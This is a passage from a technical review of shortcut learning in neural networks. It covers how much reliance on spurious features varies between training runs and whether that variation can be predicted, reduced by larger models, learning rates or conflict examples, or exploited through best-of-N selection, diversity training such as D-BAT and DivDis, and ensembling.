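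The two papers are easier to reconcile if the size of the shift matters, as Teney and colleagues propose. Under a mild shift, most features that help on ordinary data still help, so accuracy on ordinary and shifted data rises together. Under a larger shift, more of these features become misleading and the correlation weakens, and under an extreme shift it can reverse. Teney and colleagues present this ordering as informal. It implies that a developer would need to know how severe the shift will be before judging whether high accuracy on ordinary data is a good sign.

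### Can an early checkpoint predict the outcome?

Signs of shortcut learning often appear early in training. Murali and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Some patients already had a chest drain, which treats the condition, so the model could use the drain as a shortcut. The finished model's AUC was 0.94 when the diseased patients had a drain and 0.74 when they did not, with the same healthy patients in both tests.

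After one pass through the data, many images already had a very low prediction depth, with peaks at layers 4 and 40 that barely changed afterwards. Maps of the image regions that influenced these layers highlighted drains and irrelevant marks. In every dataset with a shortcut that Murali and colleagues monitored, this warning sign appeared within two passes, when accuracy alone would not have revealed the shortcut.

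A low depth only shows that the network has found an easy feature. This is suspicious in a task that radiologists find hard, but would be normal in one where the core feature is also easy. Someone still has to look at the maps and judge whether the feature is legitimate.

The method also detects a shortcut in a dataset, which is different from forecasting how much a particular run will rely on it. In four repeated runs on several image sets, the distributions of prediction depth were similar and the order of difficulty stayed the same. This consistency makes the method's warning about a shortcut dependable, but a measurement that hardly changes between runs cannot explain why the runs end up different. A better test would measure prediction depth early in each run on the digit and white-patch combination, where the final models did differ.

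A run's weights may reveal more about which feature it will rely on. In Juneja and colleagues' experiments, a finished BERT model's position relative to the two clusters explained at least 42% of the variance in HANS accuracy, and on QQP a run's cluster could be partly predicted before fine-tuning ended. But calculating this position requires many other trained models for comparison.

Testing an early checkpoint directly on conflict examples is simpler, but a run can later switch rules. Qin and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that transformers can switch from the linear to the hierarchical rule long after their ordinary accuracy has stopped improving. Their own unstable runs moved back and forth between the two. An early score of 0% could therefore be followed by any final score from 0% to 100%, so a forecast would need to consider how steady the score had been over several checkpoints.

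A developer also cannot find a good seed by training a small model first, because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the same seed produces unrelated initial weights in models of different sizes. In their experiments, which used the same data and settings for every seed, performance improved steadily with model size for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others.

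## Can the variation be reduced or put to use?

Since a developer can't reliably tell in advance which run will use the core feature, the remaining options are to change the training recipe so that the choice of run matters less, or to train several models and use their differences.

A new training recipe can lower average reliance on the shortcut without narrowing the spread between runs. If every run scores near 0% on conflict examples, the spread is small, and a partial remedy may widen it by improving only some of the runs, as happened with Zhao and colleagues' grammar models.

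### Larger models and longer training

Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned each language model six times and compared results after one pass through the data and after six. The table gives median accuracies on MNLI and on the lexical-overlap part of HANS.

| Model | MNLI | Agreeing pairs | Conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, one pass | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% |
| BERT-large, six passes | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
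| RoBERTa-base, one pass | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% |
| RoBERTa-base, six passes | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa-large, one pass | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa-large, six passes | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% |

Longer training had mostly made the smaller BERT answer "implied" less often, but it made these three models more accurate on HANS overall. The average of the two HANS accuracies rose from 59% to 75% for BERT-large and from 55% to 87% for RoBERTa-base, while accuracy on MNLI rose by about a point.

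The benefit of longer training varies by task. On a paraphrase test with rearranged words, the best model got only 42% of conflict pairs right after six training passes. When models had to judge whether a passage answers a question, five more passes made almost no difference.

Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models' advantage comes from pretraining. Larger pretrained models were only slightly better than smaller ones at predicting words in common kinds of sentences, but clearly better in unusual ones. That might help them learn from the few training examples that contradict a shortcut, though the experiment doesn't test this directly.

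These figures are medians, so they show typical reliance rather than how much it varies between runs. For most models, three of the six runs also used a different learning rate from the other three. Zhou, Nie and colleagues measured the variation and found that it did not consistently shrink as models improved.

### Large learning rates

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) found that higher rates reduced reliance on shortcuts in several kinds of network. Most of its datasets were artificial, such as digits whose colour usually matched the label, but higher rates also improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

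The proposed explanation assumes that the network learns the shortcut first. A large learning rate then makes its scores grow quickly, so it becomes confidently wrong on conflict examples. With the logistic loss, if the network gives every example a score of size m in the direction of the shortcut, a conflict example has exp(m) times as much influence on the weights as an agreeing one. If one training example in 40 is a conflict example, these examples together supply about 16% of the total influence at m = 2, but 91% at m = 6. In the experiments, test accuracy was higher when conflict examples had dominated the loss at some point in training. This is a correlation, and the mechanism can't work if the training data contain no conflict examples.

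The main results are averages over at least three seeds, so they too describe average reliance. The researchers stopped raising the learning rate when training broke down or test accuracy fell sharply for any seed. Near that limit, a higher rate could widen the spread between runs even if it helped most of them.

### Examples that break the correlation

In Liu and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, standard training gave higher average worst-group accuracy when conflict examples made up 5% of the training data, and the spread fell from 6.9 to 1.5 points. The spread did not narrow consistently for other training methods.

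Adding a few examples may achieve little. *Diversify and Disambiguate* started from a version of Waterbirds with no minority-group images and added between 4 and 128 labelled ones. Even 128 would be less than 3% of the training set. Ordinary training with the extra labels did worse than retraining only the last layer on a balanced set of the same size. Both did worse with 128 labels than the paper's own method, described below, did with four.

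### Keeping the best of several runs

If runs really differ, a developer can score each on a stress test and keep the best. The benefit depends on how much of the measured spread is real. Let T be the standard deviation of true accuracy between runs, and M the larger standard deviation of the measured scores, which includes noise from the limited number of test examples. If both are roughly normally distributed, the best of ten runs will score about 1.54 × M above the average, but its expected true advantage is only

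1.54 × T² / M.

On Waterbirds, T was about 6.6 points without exceptions in training, and the small validation group of waterbirds on land adds noise of about 4.3 points. The best of ten runs would appear 12 points better than average but would really be about 8.5 points better. If exceptions in the training data reduced T to 1 point, the best run would still appear 6.6 points better, but its true advantage would be 0.4 points. The developer therefore needs a second set of conflict examples to check the chosen run.

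In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) trained 64 small classifiers with different seeds on top of one frozen ResNet-50 to recognise activities such as climbing in unfamiliar surroundings. The classifiers averaged 62.0% accuracy, and the best one, which they picked using the test labels, scored 64.9%. On a test set of 1,000 images, independent errors alone could put the best of 64 as much as 3.6 points above the average, so most of this 2.9-point gain may be noise.

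Noise accounts for very little of the 12-point spread among the 100 BERT runs. Keeping the best of ten would raise accuracy on the lexical-overlap conflict pairs by about 18 points, from an average of 28% to about 46%, which is still worse than guessing. The chosen model might also do poorly on other stress tests, since D'Amour and colleagues found that performance on one correlates only weakly with performance on another.

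Selection requires a known shortcut, labelled conflict examples and several times the computation. A developer who has the labels could use them to retrain the last layer instead, which worked well for Kirichenko and colleagues on Waterbirds.

Selection also fails if good runs are too rare. Teney and colleagues found none when they trained models on images that each combined a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object. Each part predicted the label, but in five sets of 32 models trained with different seeds, every model used only the handwritten digit.

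### Forcing models apart

Teney and colleagues trained a collection of models together and penalised similarity between them, to get models that use the other parts of the input. They measured similarity by input gradients, which indicate how much a model's score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. The penalty for two models is the dot product of their gradients, which is large when both respond to the same parts in the same way.

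In the two-weight model of the first section, a model's gradient is its pair of weights. Both pairs of models below fit the training data equally well, but the dot product is 4 for (2, 1) and (1, 2) and 0 for (3, 0) and (0, 3). The penalty is therefore lower for the pair in which one model uses only the core feature and the other uses only the shortcut.

The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each collection when only one part of the image predicts the label. The last row is for models that had only that part to learn from.

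| Collection | Digit | House number | Clothing | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 seeds, no penalty | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 models with penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 96 models with penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

The other two methods compare the models' answers instead of their gradients. Both need unlabelled images in which the shortcut and the core feature sometimes conflict. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduces D-BAT, which trains one model normally, then trains a second to fit the same labelled data while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled images.

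*Diversify and Disambiguate* introduced DivDis, which trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Its loss is

Σᵢ CE(i) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(i, j) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(i),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the second and third terms.

- CE(i) is the cross-entropy of head i, the average of −ln(probability it gives to the correct label) on the labelled training data.
- MI(i, j) is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled images. If P(u, v) is the probability that head i answers u and head j answers v, it equals the sum over all u and v of P(u, v) × ln[P(u, v) / (Pᵢ(u) × Pⱼ(v))].
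- KL(i) is the sum over all answers u of Pᵢ(u) × ln[Pᵢ(u) / P(u)], where P(u) is the expected share of label u. It discourages a head from giving every unlabelled image the same answer.

DivDis rewards heads for making independent predictions rather than opposite ones. Suppose each head predicts "waterbird" half of the time. If both heads use the background, their mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69. It is the same if one head always predicts the opposite of the other, because both still depend on the background. If one head uses the bird and the other uses the background, and all four combinations of bird and background are equally common, their mutual information is 0.

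On Waterbirds without exceptions, using two models or heads in each case, the paper reports these results:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of two independently trained models | 34.8 ± 1.0 |
| Better of two independently trained models | 36.0 ± 1.2 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 33.4 ± 1.6 |
| Better of two DivDis heads | 82.4 ± 1.9 |

Choosing between two independently trained models hardly helped, presumably because both relied on the background. DivDis raised accuracy by 46 points but did not narrow the spread, which was already within the chance limit for independent models. The comparison may understate the benefit of the gradient penalty, which Teney and colleagues found to work better with larger collections of models.

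On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, accuracy on tissue from a new hospital varied less with DivDis (90.4 ± 1.8%) than with ordinary training in *WILDS* (a standard deviation of 6.4 points). But NoisyStudent, which learns from its own guesses about unlabelled images, had an equally narrow spread (86.7 ± 1.7%) without training models to disagree. Four other methods that used unlabelled images had spreads of 4.9 to 9.2 points, so using such images doesn't guarantee stability.

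### Which model is the right one?

All three methods produce a set of models without indicating which one the developer should use. Teney and colleagues point out that the same photographs and labels could be used to train a model to recognise places instead of activities. A method given identical data in both cases must produce the same set of models, though the right choice differs. Choosing therefore requires information from outside the training data, such as labelled conflict examples or a person's inspection of which part of the image each model uses.

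DivDis can choose between two heads with few labels. It uses labels for the images where the heads disagree most, and 16 were enough. When there are two possible labels, exactly one head is right on each image where they disagree. If the better head is right on 85% of these images, one label identifies it 85% of the time and five labels identify it 97% of the time. Choosing between these heads is much easier than choosing among ordinary runs because the heads differ so much.

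In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) raise the more serious problem that the set may contain no good model. They tested D-BAT and DivDis on images that pair a digit with a car or truck, and varied how often the two agreed in the unlabelled data. D-BAT worked best when the digit and vehicle always conflicted, because a model that always disagrees with the shortcut is then always right. DivDis worked best when they agreed half the time. Outside each method's best condition, accuracy fell by up to 30 points, even though the researchers assumed that the best model in the set would always be chosen.

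This helps explain the Waterbirds result. The unlabelled images came from the original validation set, where each type of bird appears about equally often on land and on water, which suits DivDis. A developer without labels would not know whether their own images were balanced this way.

Benoit and colleagues also found that using the second-best architecture or pretraining method could lower performance by up to 20 points, and that training more than two models did not meaningfully improve it. The gradient penalty did work better with more models, but on images with four predictive parts rather than two.

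### Averaging the models

A developer who can't choose among the models can average their scores instead. This makes results more stable but doesn't necessarily reduce reliance on shortcuts. When Teney and colleagues trained 64 ordinary models on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested them on sketches, accuracy was 69.8% for a single model and 69.6% for the average of all 64, while the spread between repeats of the experiment fell from ±0.7 to ±0.2 percentage points.

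Averaging can raise accuracy when models rely on different shortcuts. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give the example of a brown dog on grass, in a task where training dogs were black, camels were brown and cows stood on grass. One model uses shape and background, and the other uses shape and fur:

| Scores | Dog | Cow | Camel |
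|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models are wrong, but their average is right, because they agree about the shape and make different mistakes.

The paper's theory extends this to more features. Suppose there are three classes, and two models each use two core features and three shortcuts, with no features in common. In a new setting, each shortcut has a 30% chance of pointing to each wrong class. If a tie counts as half an error, a single model is wrong 13.5% of the time and the average of the two only 2.7%. If both models used the same features, their average would also be wrong 13.5% of the time. The paper's formula gives 8.1% for the single model, apparently because it leaves out some of the ties.

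An experiment with digits and 32 coloured patches, each of which predicted the label in training, gave a similar result. Under the mildest shift tested, two networks with different initial weights scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and their average scored 78.6%. With only one coloured shortcut, averaging helped little because both networks learned it.

Averaging scores can't correct a mistake that all the models share, because if every model gives the same wrong label the highest score, that label also has the highest average score. When there are only two labels, as in Waterbirds, all the models that get an example wrong choose the same label, so the average can be right only if at least one model is. Averaging would therefore do almost nothing for passive sentences in HANS, where all 100 BERT runs failed.

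Averaging the weights instead of the scores produces a single network, which takes less compute to run, but it can fail if a loss barrier separates the original networks. In Lin and colleagues' simplified model, a feature that both networks use counts four times as much as one that only one of them uses when weights are averaged, and twice as much when scores are averaged. The stronger preference for shared features helps if they are core features, but it would strengthen a shared shortcut.

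Disagreement between models can be a warning even when their average prediction is wrong, and Pagliardini and colleagues designed D-BAT partly for this. But models can disagree even when none of them has learned the core feature. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) describes an ensemble trained on digits whose colour perfectly predicted the label. Its members had learned little besides colour, and they disagreed with full confidence on nearly all test images.

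*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that making models differ is harder in language than in images. Diversity losses overcame image classifiers' preference for digits over objects, and ensembles of larger image classifiers trained with these losses outperformed ensembles whose members differed only by chance. The losses did not appear to help language models, although ensembles of small language models did better on unfamiliar data than single larger ones. Concentrating on difficult examples to make the language models differ led them either to the same solutions as ordinary ensembles or to new spurious correlations.
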